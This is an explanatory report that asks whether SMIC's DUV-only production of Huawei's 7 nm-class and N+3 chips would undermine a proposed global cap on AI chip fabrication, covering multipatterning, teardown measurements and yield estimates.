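# Whether Chinese Chipmaking Without EUV Would Undermine a Global Cap on AI Chip Fabrication

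## What a global fabrication cap is and why EUV matters to it

A fabrication cap is an agreed limit on the number of AI chips, or the computing power in them, that the world's chip factories (fabs) may produce in a given period. No such cap exists. Advocates think one would slow AI development because companies train the most capable AI systems on many thousands of these chips, so fewer chips should mean fewer and smaller training runs. People who think a cap could work point out that a handful of firms, nearly all in the United States or countries friendly to it, provide the machines, memory and fabs that advanced chips require. China complicates this argument. Export controls deny its fabs the most advanced lithography machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but Chinese firms make AI chips without them.

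### How an AI chip is made

A fab begins with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds circuits on it one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine called a scanner projects a pattern from a mask onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern in or lay new material over it. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangles called dies, which the manufacturer tests and cuts apart. Some dies have defects, and the yield is the share that work.

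How fine a pattern a scanner can print in one exposure depends largely on the wavelength of its light. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the best that China's fabs have, use 193 nm light and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light. Finer patterns fit more transistors into each square millimetre. The industry labels successive process generations "7 nm-class", "5 nm-class" and so on, although these labels no longer correspond to any length on the chip.

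An AI chip is sold as a package of several dies, whose parts the research group Epoch AI describes in a 2026 report on the Chinese company Huawei's chips. A logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that links them through thousands of tiny connections. Assembling these parts is called advanced packaging. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power per chip put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. A country that wants to make AI chips therefore needs logic dies, memory and packaging, and the scarcest of the three limits its output.

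Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines one H100e as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits gives a score called total processing performance, which for the H100 is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip with half that score counts as 0.5 H100e, and a million such chips count as 500,000 H100e.

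The unit measures peak speed on paper and leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software. Epoch AI thinks the real performance of Huawei's chips falls further below their paper figure than that of Nvidia's chips does, mainly because Huawei's software is less mature. The cap itself also needs a unit like this, because manufacturers could get around a limit on only the number of chips by making each chip bigger.

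### What has been proposed

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lays the groundwork with four reasons why governments could control AI through computing hardware: large amounts of it are detectable, states can exclude people from using it, it is quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree, since people can copy them easily. The paper also notes that a 7 nm-class chip in Huawei phones had led some observers to think export controls were speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency, while others replied that China had begun pursuing it long before the October 2022 controls.

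Most proposals limit how chips are used rather than how many are made. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for instance, calls for a hard cap on the computation used to train a system and a limit on how fast the trained system may run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only two would cap chip production, though six would track it in some way.

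*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the more explicit of the two proposals. Governments would agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip and then set ceilings on output. Countries or blocs (the paper's examples are the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) would divide quotas among their own manufacturers and coordinate through a treaty or a "Chip Producers Alliance". The paper's models are OPEC and the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances. A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a threshold and would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would check against the factory's real output. A chipmaker that cheated could lose its licence, pay fines, or be blacklisted and cut off from lithography tools and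 design software.

China is not on that list of quota-setting countries, and the blacklist deters only manufacturers that have to buy from abroad. Al Ramiah and colleagues also don't give a number for the ceiling.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at every cognitive task. Its main limit bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and a cap on chip production supports that limit. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, may limit the world's annual production of AI chips so that no member accumulates enough capacity for a quick breakout. The cap should allow for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". Inspectors would follow each chip from the fab through packaging to a declared data centre, and production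 would stop wherever they could not do so.

The draft bars members from selling AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states that stay out. Members would need special authorisation even to sell those states ordinary chips at 28 nm or better. If an outsider still appears to be working towards superintelligence, members may respond first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. The commentary also considers a total ban on new AI chips if monitoring fails.

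Inspectors would have specific things to check under either scheme. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to verify that fabs don't exceed a maximum number of chips, surveillance to detect new fabs under construction, and shutdowns that outsiders can confirm from satellite images and electricity use.

### Why enforcement looks feasible

The table shows the main chokepoints, which are inputs with so few suppliers that withholding them stops or slows production elsewhere. It draws on Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026).

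| Input | Main suppliers | Country | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | Netherlands | Sole maker of commercial machines |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML | Netherlands | 98.7% of the market |
| Optics and lasers for EUV scanners | Zeiss, Trumpf | Germany | Zeiss's EUV optics subsidiary works only with ASML |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of the market |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States | Nearly all supply outside China |
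| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC | Taiwan | No rival at similar scale or yield |

Five governments could therefore withhold most of what a newcomer would need. Taiwan complicates the diplomacy because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many states do not recognise it. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

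Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from this concentration that controls on production would be technically sufficient today. They argue that in the worst case governments could halt new chips altogether, because so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers exist. They also think no one could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex to hide. As the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls, smaller and cruder fabs would become useful and production controls would weaken, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become the bigger problem first.

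That argument deals well with secret fabs and with known fabs that obey an order to stop. It deals less well with a large, known fab in a country that refuses the order, and Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave sovereignty out of their analysis. Scher and colleagues concede that China has "an emerging domestic supply chain" for AI chips, but they treat it as a caveat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns more generally that countries could in time build their own chip production, which would end control through the supply chain.

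China already has firms at the main steps of making AI chips. Huawei designs the chips, SMIC fabricates logic dies and CXMT makes memory. Two smaller companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng, are trying to build scanners, where China is furthest behind the leader.

EUV looks like the strongest chokepoint for that reason. According to the AI Futures Project, an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. In 2019 the United States pressed the Dutch government to block a sale to China, and no EUV machine has entered China since. TSMC makes most AI chips on 5 nm-class processes, using EUV. If every useful AI chip needed EUV, controlling who receives ASML's machines would amount to controlling who can make AI chips, and a cap would need few other controls.

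A fab can make 7 nm chips with immersion DUV instead of EUV by printing the densest layers in several passes (multipatterning). TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, a year before any chipmaker used ASML's EUV tools in commercial production. Without EUV, production is slower and more expensive, and each chip has less computing power. Lack of EUV therefore limits how many AI chips a country can make outside a cap and how good they are, but the size of that limit is an empirical question. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Whether that is negligible depends on how tight the cap is and how fast Huawei's output grows.

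### China inside the cap and China outside it

What China's fabs mean for a cap depends heavily on whether China has signed it.

Suppose China has joined a treaty on terms like those Scher and colleagues propose. SMIC's output then counts towards the agreed total, and inspectors track its chips from the factory onwards. China needs the Council's consent to import chipmaking equipment, and in deciding, the Council must weigh the risk that China will later withdraw. The draft also restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI chips, so it would control work on a denser process at SMIC or on a Chinese EUV machine for making AI chips. China could still cheat, or it could maintain its fabs and leave. The draft requires a departing member to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment, but a government that had decided to leave might well refuse.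 Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

Surprise inspections are another weakness. The Council approves them by consensus, and China sits on the Council, so on a plain reading China could block a surprise inspection of its own fabs. The United States would then have to rely on routine monitoring and its own intelligence, which the draft protects.

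Now suppose China stays out. Other states can see its fabs, but nobody inspects them. Those states can refuse China chips, tools, parts and perhaps access to rented computing power, but China keeps the scanners it has already imported. The remaining options are sanctions and force, and threatening a nuclear power with air strikes on its chip industry is very different from threatening a small state. Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on controlling the supply chain. If China signs and later leaves, the same applies from the day it leaves, and it starts with whatever capacity the treaty let it keep.

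Countries other than China could also hold out, but they would start with much less, since no other state outside the group of suppliers has anything like China's chain of firms. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China, acting together, could get nearly all other countries to join.

### Three tests of "undermine"

People who say that Chinese chips would undermine a cap can mean different things, and evidence that settles one claim may not settle the others.

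The training-run test is whether a holdout can make enough chips to train a frontier AI system. The number needed depends on the size of the run and the time available. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 12,000 H100s, and one of 10^27 takes ten times as many. The US executive order of 2023 required companies to report runs above 10^26 operations, which no publicly known model had reached when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* came out. "Frontier" can mean the largest run that anyone performs or the smallest run that is dangerous. A working cap would stop the largest run from growing, but the smallest dangerous run would keep shrinking as better algorithms reduce the computation that a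 given capability requires.

The share test compares a holdout's yearly output, in H100e, with what the cap allows everyone else. The result depends as much on the level of the cap as on the holdout's fabs. Suppose a holdout makes 5% as much computing power as the rest of the world makes now. If the holdout's output doesn't change, a cap that freezes the others at today's level leaves the ratio at 5%, while one that cuts their output to a tenth raises it to 50%. The ratio is relevant to who leads in AI and to how much of the world's new computing power the treaty covers, but it is a poor measure of danger for anyone who fears a single catastrophic system. Scher and colleagues take that view of chips in general, holding that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

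The withdrawal test is political because it depends on whether growth in a holdout's production would lead signatories to leave the cap. Signatories give up chips they could have made, and they may accept a small, static producer outside the agreement more easily than one whose output doubles every year, even if both make the same amount today. Expectations therefore matter as much as current output. Warning time matters too, because a signatory that can rebuild its production quickly has less reason to leave early. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it, yet the treaty still has about 190 members. Scher and colleagues doubt that an AI agreement could survive similar failures, because they regard even one superintelligence built by an outsider as comparable to a large nuclear war.

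## How SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips and denser ones without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), was shipping 7 nm-class chips by 2022 and now ships denser ones. It makes them by multipatterning with immersion DUV scanners, because a single exposure cannot print their finest features. Extra exposures matter for a fabrication cap because they take scanner time, which reduces the number of wafers a fab can process with the scanners it has.

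### What one exposure can print

Engineers measure the density of a pattern by its pitch, the distance from one edge of a line to the same edge of the next line. When lines and gaps are equally wide, half the pitch is the width of a line. The smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure is:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* explains that the coefficient k1 covers everything else that affects resolution, including how light strikes the mask. Engineers can lower k1 with better illumination and mask designs, but ASML puts its physical limit at 0.25. The limit exists because fine lines on a mask split the light into separate beams, which spread further apart as the lines get finer. The lens has to catch at least two beams to reproduce the lines. If the pitch is too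 small, it catches only one, and the wafer receives even light with no pattern.

A lens working in air can't have a numerical aperture above 1. The water in an immersion scanner raises it to 1.35, the value for ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* and the highest that any immersion scanner has. At the physical limit, then:

- Immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 35.7 nm, a pitch of about 71 nm
- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 = 10.2 nm, a pitch of about 20 nm

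Production scanners fall a little short of this. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, another immersion machine, has a resolution of 38 nm, which means a pitch of 76 nm and a k1 of about 0.27. Environmental Expert's *Model TWINSCAN NXE* lists a resolution of 13 nm, or a pitch of 26 nm, for one of ASML's EUV scanners. Fabs also want some margin, so the practical limit for one DUV exposure is a pitch of 76 to 80 nm. SMIC's newest process, N+3, is consistent with this limit: the wiring layers that chipmakers usually design for a single DUV exposure have pitches of 80 to 82 nm, according to Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026).

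Better immersion scanners won't change this limit much. ASML had demonstrated a resolution of 36.5 nm by 2007, according to *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007), and its later immersion machines improved mainly in speed and alignment.

However, the formula limits only how closely a scanner can pack lines together. A fab can make a single line much thinner than 38 nm by printing it and then trimming it with an etch. That leaves empty space between the lines, and every form of multipatterning uses a later step to put more lines there.

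### Printing a layer in several passes

Suppose a layer needs wires every 40 nm. In litho-etch-litho-etch, software assigns alternate wires to two masks, so the wires on each mask are 80 nm apart. The fab coats the wafer with light-sensitive resist, exposes it through the first mask, and etches the pattern into a tough temporary layer called a hard mask. It then strips the resist, applies a new coat, exposes it through the second mask with the pattern shifted by 40 nm, and etches the hard mask again. The hard mask now holds the pattern for both sets of wires, and a final etch transfers it to the material underneath. A third or fourth mask can divide the pattern further.

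This method suits irregular layouts, such as the holes for vertical connections between wiring layers, because each mask can carry any shapes. Its weakness is that the gap between neighbouring wires depends on where the second exposure lands.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids the need to align two exposures. The fab prints temporary lines, called mandrels, 80 nm apart and covers them with a thin film of even thickness. It then etches straight down, which clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the mandrels' side walls. When the fab removes the mandrels, the film from the side walls remains as thin upright lines called spacers. Each mandrel had two side walls, so there are twice as many lines, 40 nm apart. Their positions depend on the width of the mandrels and the thickness of the film, which a fab can control more tightly than the alignment of two exposures.

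Self-aligned quadruple patterning does this twice, using the first set of spacers as mandrels for the second, which reduces the pitch to a quarter of what the scanner printed. Ahmad and Wagner reconstructed how SMIC makes the fins (thin upright ridges of silicon that carry current) of its N+3 transistors. They concluded that the scanner prints lines 128 nm apart, which two rounds of spacers turn into fins 32 nm apart.

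A single exposure can print lines at a pitch as small as 76 nm. Double patterning reduces that to 38 nm, and quadruple patterning to 19 nm. Both techniques suit the fins, gates and lowest wiring layers, which are made of long parallel lines.

Spacers form closed loops around the mandrels, so the fab also needs masks to cut the lines where the design calls for a break. These cut masks have the same resolution limit. At a wire pitch of 40 nm, cuts on every second wire are 80 nm apart, so two masks can place a cut on every wire in a row. At 32.5 nm, they are only 65 nm apart, which is too close for one mask, so the same row takes three. Including the exposure that printed the mandrels, the layer takes four exposures. An EUV scanner could in principle print the wires and their gaps in one exposure.

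Designers can space cuts farther apart to save masks, so a real layer may need fewer masks. SMIC now appears to expose some N+3 layers up to four times, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

### Alignment, and what designers give up

Overlay error is how far one pattern lands from its intended position relative to another. In litho-etch-litho-etch, this error directly changes the spacing between wires. If wires and gaps are each 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 2.5 nm to one side, one gap shrinks to 17.5 nm and the next widens to 22.5 nm. Wires can short-circuit across the narrower gaps. Self-aligned methods avoid this problem for the lines but not for the cuts, and a misplaced cut can nick the neighboring wire or fail to sever its target.

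Scanners have become much better at alignment. Raaijmakers (2021) reports that ASML reduced the overlay error of its best immersion machines from 3 nm in 2010 to 1 nm in the NXT:2050i. Overlay error also depends on whether the same machine makes both exposures. ASML (2015) claimed 1.2 nm for its NXT:1980Di on a "dedicated chuck", meaning that both exposures use the same wafer holder in the same machine. The 1980Fi has an error of 2.5 nm when one machine has to match the work of another. A fab can therefore improve accuracy by keeping each wafer on one scanner, but it then has less freedom to send wafers to whichever machine is idle.

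Alignment errors also accumulate across masks. If a fab aligns two masks separately to the same earlier layer, each with a typical error of 1.5 nm, the typical error between the two masks is about 2.1 nm. Chris Mack, a lithography expert and co-founder of the semiconductor firm Fractilia, says in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that with four masks on a layer, the overlay errors and the variations from each processing step build up.

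Designers can protect a chip from these errors by leaving more space around its features and by using only shapes that the process prints well, typically straight wires that all run in one direction on a given layer. This makes the chip bigger. Their software also has to split each layer into masks correctly. Huawei has no access to the leading Western design tools, but it has shipped several generations of phone chips designed with Chinese software.

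Some restrictions on SMIC's customers have little to do with lithography. TSMC offers designers on its N6 process (a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV for some layers) two sets of standard circuit blocks, one for density and one for speed. Ahmad and Wagner found only the dense blocks in the N+3 chip they examined. They attributed this to SMIC's smaller customer base and to limited Chinese design software.

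### What the teardowns measured

SMIC publishes almost nothing about these processes, so the evidence comes from laboratories that buy Huawei phones, slice up the processor and measure it under an electron microscope. TechInsights did this in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S from the Mate 60 Pro. It identified the process as SMIC's N+2 and concluded from the pitches of the gates, fins and lower wiring that it was 7 nm-class. The die measured 107 mm², almost the same as the 105 mm² of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on a 5 nm-class process until export controls stopped it.

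In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified SMIC's next process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 Pro Max. Six months later, Ahmad and Wagner of the research firm SemiAnalysis published detailed dimensions and compared the chip with a cheap MediaTek phone processor that TSMC makes on N6.

The table gives their measurements, all in nanometres except density. M0 is the lowest wiring layer, which connects transistors inside a circuit block. M1 to M3 are the layers above it. Most of the N+2 values follow from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report.

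| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Fin pitch | – | 30–32 | 34 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| M0 pitch | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| M1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| M3 pitch | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

These densities are calculated from standard cells, the small blocks of equal height that chip designers use to build logic. Each cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches. Ahmad and Wagner take two common cells, a simple logic gate and a flip-flop (which stores one bit), weight them 60% and 40%, and calculate how many transistors would fit in a square millimetre filled with them. For a given set of cells, this density is inversely proportional to gate pitch times cell height. The figure of about 93 for N+2 follows from the same relationship, assuming its cells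 are the same number of gate pitches wide. A real chip is less dense because wiring and other structures take up room.

N+3 is therefore about 22% denser than N+2. The chip's layout supports that figure. One of the Kirin 9030's processor cores has almost the same design as its predecessor on N+2 but takes up about 22% less area. The change in gate pitch and cell height accounts for an 18% reduction, and better layout probably accounts for the rest.

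SMIC's M1 and M2 layers, with pitches of 38 and 40 nm, are as tight as double patterning allows. M0, at 32.5 nm, is tighter than that, and Ahmad and Wagner see signs of quadruple patterning there, including wires of alternating width. They found no layer on TSMC's N6 that needs more than double patterning.

SMIC's tightest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest laptop processors, which have an M0 pitch of 36 nm, but this is weak evidence of how the two processes compare overall. M0 wires run only short distances inside a cell, and Intel can space them farther apart because its 18A process delivers power from the back of the wafer.

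Much of N+3's density comes from changes to the cells that don't require finer printing. SMIC uses two fins per transistor, where early processes of this type had three or four, and separates neighbouring cells with one dummy gate instead of two. TSMC's N6 has both features. SMIC also shortens the cell by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, which TSMC didn't need to do on N6. With this change and tighter wiring, N+3 is 5% denser than N6, which TSMC regards as a mature process.

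The measured gate pitch on N+3 is 9.5% smaller than on N+2. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* had earlier inferred from TechInsights' wording that fin and gate pitch had hardly changed and that SMIC's gains came from the wiring, which was wrong at least for the gates.

### Whether N+3 is a 5 nm-class process

Several articles give N+3's density as 125 million transistors per mm² instead of 113 million. In *Kirin 9030*, a thread on the SemiWiki forum, Chen (2025) traced the higher figure to a post on the Chinese social network Weibo of 24 March 2025. An account on X repeated it the same day, more than eight months before TechInsights confirmed that the process was in a product. By November, a news article had used it to call the Kirin 9030 a 5 nm-grade chip, comparable to Samsung's 5LPE process.

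Members of the forum tried to work out what dimensions would produce such a density. One predicted a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 220 nm, which gives 124 to 125 million. The measured values were 57 and 228 nm. The two small differences multiply, and together they account for nearly all of the gap between 125 and 113 million. The lower figure deserves more trust because it is based on measurements of a chip, but these come from only a few slices, so its last digit means little.

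A paper by He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, gives a still higher density for the Kirin 9030 Pro, about 155 million transistors per mm², according to ITHome's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. Ahmad and Wagner measured the same processor, so the difference presumably comes from the counting method, and comparing Huawei's figure with a TSMC figure calculated from standard cells would be a mistake.

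On the standard-cell measure, TSMC's N5 has roughly 138 million transistors per mm². N+3 is 18% less dense than N5 and 5% denser than N6, which puts it about a fifth of the way from N6 to N5. TechInsights likewise judged it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. "Improved 7 nm-class" therefore describes N+3 better than "5 nm-class".

The "5 nm" label has misled people before. In 2025, reports from China said a Huawei laptop contained a 5 nm chip from SMIC. TechInsights examined the chip and found that it was made with SMIC's N+2 process, as LaPedus recounts in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen called SMIC's next process "5.5 nm".

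SMIC is further behind TSMC's more recent N3P process, which is a generation beyond N5. N+3 is also 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A, one of today's leading processes. The gap is larger in efficiency than in density. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. The more advanced TSMC processes that Apple uses explain part of the difference, as does Apple's better core design.

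At lower density, the same AI chip design takes up more silicon. A die that fills 800 mm² on N5 would need about 970 mm² on N+3 and nearly 1,200 mm² on N+2 if every part grew in proportion. The actual increase is probably smaller, because memory cells vary less in size between processes than logic does. But 970 mm² is more than a scanner can print as one die. A designer who can't use N5 has to cut the chip down or split it in two, and both options yield less computing power per wafer.

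### What multipatterning costs

Mack gives a rule of thumb that the industry adopted when EUV was new. Three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and EUV is cheaper than four or more.

Together, this rule and the arithmetic for cut masks show roughly at what pitch working without EUV becomes more expensive. At 38 nm or more, a wiring layer needs at most three exposures, one for the mandrels and up to two for the cuts, and DUV costs about the same as EUV or less. Below 38 nm, the layer needs a second round of spacers, with more deposition and etching, and may need a third cut mask, so EUV would be cheaper. N+2 stays at or above 38 nm, as did TSMC's original 7 nm process, but N+3 goes below it at M0. The estimate is crude because it assumes closely packed cuts and ignores all costs except exposures, but it suggests that N+2 was not a particularly wasteful way to make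 chips.

The cost of a chip depends on how many working chips each wafer yields, as well as on the cost of the wafer. "You don't sell wafers, you sell die," Mack says. Looser design rules make each die larger, so fewer fit on a wafer that costs tens of thousands of dollars, and extra processing steps create more opportunities for defects. heise online considers N+3 expensive and probably dependent on state subsidy.

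EUV exposures involve relatively few photons, so random variation in where they land blurs the pattern. Fabs can correct this with a higher dose of light, but that raises the cost of each exposure and offsets some of EUV's advantage.

The American memory maker Micron developed a generation of memory chips without EUV and competed with rivals who used it on many layers, though it has since adopted EUV. This suggests that good engineering can greatly extend what DUV can make. Mack thinks China could probably get far with DUV too, if it had everything normally used alongside immersion lithography and designed its chips to suit multipatterning. He adds that memory is much easier to make than logic because its structures repeat.

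A government that regards AI chips as strategic may not care much about cost, but it can't as easily buy more scanner time when export controls restrict the supply of scanners. The 1980Fi has a nominal throughput of 330 wafers an hour, so one machine finishes 110 wafers an hour for a layer that needs three exposures and about 82 for a layer that needs four. ASML's EUV scanner does at least 160 an hour in a single exposure. Most layers of a chip still need only one DUV exposure, so a whole wafer takes less extra time than these numbers suggest. Even so, lost output is the main drawback of multipatterning for a holdout that can't buy more scanners.

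### How far DUV can go

SMIC has not announced a successor to N+3. Ahmad and Wagner have estimated what one might look like, based on how much further N+3's dimensions could shrink and on what other companies have achieved.

Ahmad and Wagner's hypothetical N+4 would run four M0 wires through each cell, where N+3 has five, and would narrow the gap between the two types of transistor in the cell, as Intel and TSMC have done on later processes. The cell height would fall from 228 to 198 nm, and the gate pitch would shrink to 54 nm, which Intel reached without EUV. Together these changes would give 137.8 million transistors per mm², matching TSMC's N5. The M2 pitch would have to shrink to about 35 nm, and the M1 pitch to 36 nm unless SMIC accepted much sparser wiring on that layer. Both pitches are below the limit of double patterning, so SMIC would probably use quadruple patterning on wiring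 layers that now need only double. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible by itself but expect the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3, with a longer development time and less room for error.

N+5 would move power wiring and some contacts to the back of the wafer. This would free space on the front, so cells could shrink to 170 nm in height even as the tightest wire pitch loosened slightly to about 34 nm. Density would be 163.6 million transistors per square millimeter, about the same as the faster, less dense version of Intel's 18A. SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers, align patterns on both sides and connect the two. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach this density but not at a competitive cost.

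Beyond that, they expect Huawei to rely on stacking logic dies, which it has already begun to do. TechNode (2026) reports that Huawei attributes the higher density of its new Kirin 9050 Pro to two stacked layers rather than a finer process. One analyst infers from die images that the chip's logic layer is made on N+3.

None of these steps runs into the resolution limit. Quadruple patterning can in theory print wires 19 nm apart. The tightest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, and Ahmad and Wagner's outlines of N+4 and N+5 don't call for tighter ones. The wavelength of the light limits what one exposure can print, and SMIC can't change that without a different kind of scanner. But it can keep adding exposures until the errors between masks take up too much of the space between features. How soon that happens depends on how accurate its scanners are and how well it controls film thicknesses and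 etches. SMIC would approach this physical limit gradually, with more of the dies on each wafer failing as it got closer.

Other limits would remain even if SMIC had EUV. Ahmad and Wagner put the practical minimum gate pitch at 48 nm for any chipmaker, because tighter gates are too hard to make reliably, and N+3 is already at 57 nm. Narrower copper wires also have higher resistance, even when they are printed with EUV.

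Mack doubts that a 3 nm or 2 nm process could be "economically viable without EUV", but a state may choose to pay for a process that no commercial foundry would run. Moving to a denser process could still reduce the total number of transistors a fab makes. N+3 puts about 22% more transistors on a wafer than N+2, so the total falls if the additional exposures and failed dies reduce the number of good wafers by more than about 18%. A holdout that wants as much computing power as possible from a fixed set of scanners might then do better to make some of its AI chips on N+2, though those chips would use more electricity.

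## Yield and wafer capacity at SMIC

The number of AI dies a fab can make depends on how many wafers it processes and how many working dies it gets from each. Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields, and SMIC doesn't disclose how much of its capacity is 7 nm-class, so outsiders have to estimate both. Their estimates differ by a factor of two or more, but are still precise enough to tell whether China could make thousands or millions of AI dies a year outside a cap.

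### Why large dies fail more often

The simplest yield model assumes that defects land on a wafer at random, with the same average density everywhere, and that a single defect ruins a die. The chance that a die has no defects is then:

yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

If 70% of dies of a given size work, 49% of dies twice that size will work, because both halves have to be free of defects.

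Epoch AI applies the model to the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+2. The die measures 137 mm², and Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70%. That implies a defect density of −ln(0.70) / 1.37 cm², or about 0.26 defects per cm². At the same density, an 800 mm² die, near the size limit, would have a yield of 12%.

A wafer also holds fewer large dies, and loses more of its area around the edge. For a wafer of diameter d and dies of area A, a common approximation is:

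dies per wafer = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

The table applies both formulas to a 300 mm wafer with 0.26 defects per cm².

| Die area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 64 | 8 |

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the 950, has two of about 400 mm². In this example, one wafer supplies enough good dies for seven 910Cs or twenty-five 950s. Each 950 contains only 60% as much logic silicon as a 910C, but the smaller dies give Huawei about twice as much working silicon per wafer. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

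Small dies help less when the process has fewer defects. At 0.1 defects per cm², the wafer would provide only 1.4 times as much working silicon in 400 mm² dies as in 665 mm² ones. Small dies also require Huawei to package and connect more chips to get the same computing power.

The model probably underestimates yields for large dies. Defects tend to cluster, so several may fall on one die and leave its neighbours clean. A standard formula that allows for moderate clustering, fitted to the same 70% yield for the phone chip, gives 41% for a 400 mm² die and 26% for a 665 mm² die.

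Some defective dies can still be sold. An AI chip contains many copies of the same processing core, so the manufacturer can disable a faulty one and sell the die as a slower model. The 910B, an earlier Ascend with a single logic die of about 665 mm², appears to have 25 AI cores, according to Tom's Hardware. If the cores take up 60% of the die (a guess), then at 0.26 defects per cm², half of the dies have no defect outside the cores, and 92% have no more than two bad cores. If Huawei sells every die that meets both conditions, its usable yield is 46% (50% × 92%), even though only 18% of the dies are perfect. The slowest dies sold, with two cores disabled, would lose 8% of their peak speed.

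### What outsiders know about SMIC's yields

Most published figures come from anonymous sources. Reuters reported yields for two Ascend chips in November 2024, and Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) and TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) repeated them. Three months later, the Financial Times reported a higher figure, which DIGITIMES and TechPowerUp (2025) covered. Wccftech reported an estimate from an analyst at the bank Mizuho, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* discussed a claim in the Korean press.

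| Chip | Yield | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 20% (four in five "defective") | – | Korean press, via Tom's Hardware |
| 910B | 50% | November 2024 | Reuters's sources, via Trivium China |
| 910C | about 20% | November 2024 | Reuters's sources, via TrendForce |
| 910C | nearly 40%, with a target of 60% | February 2025 | Financial Times's industry sources, via DIGITIMES |
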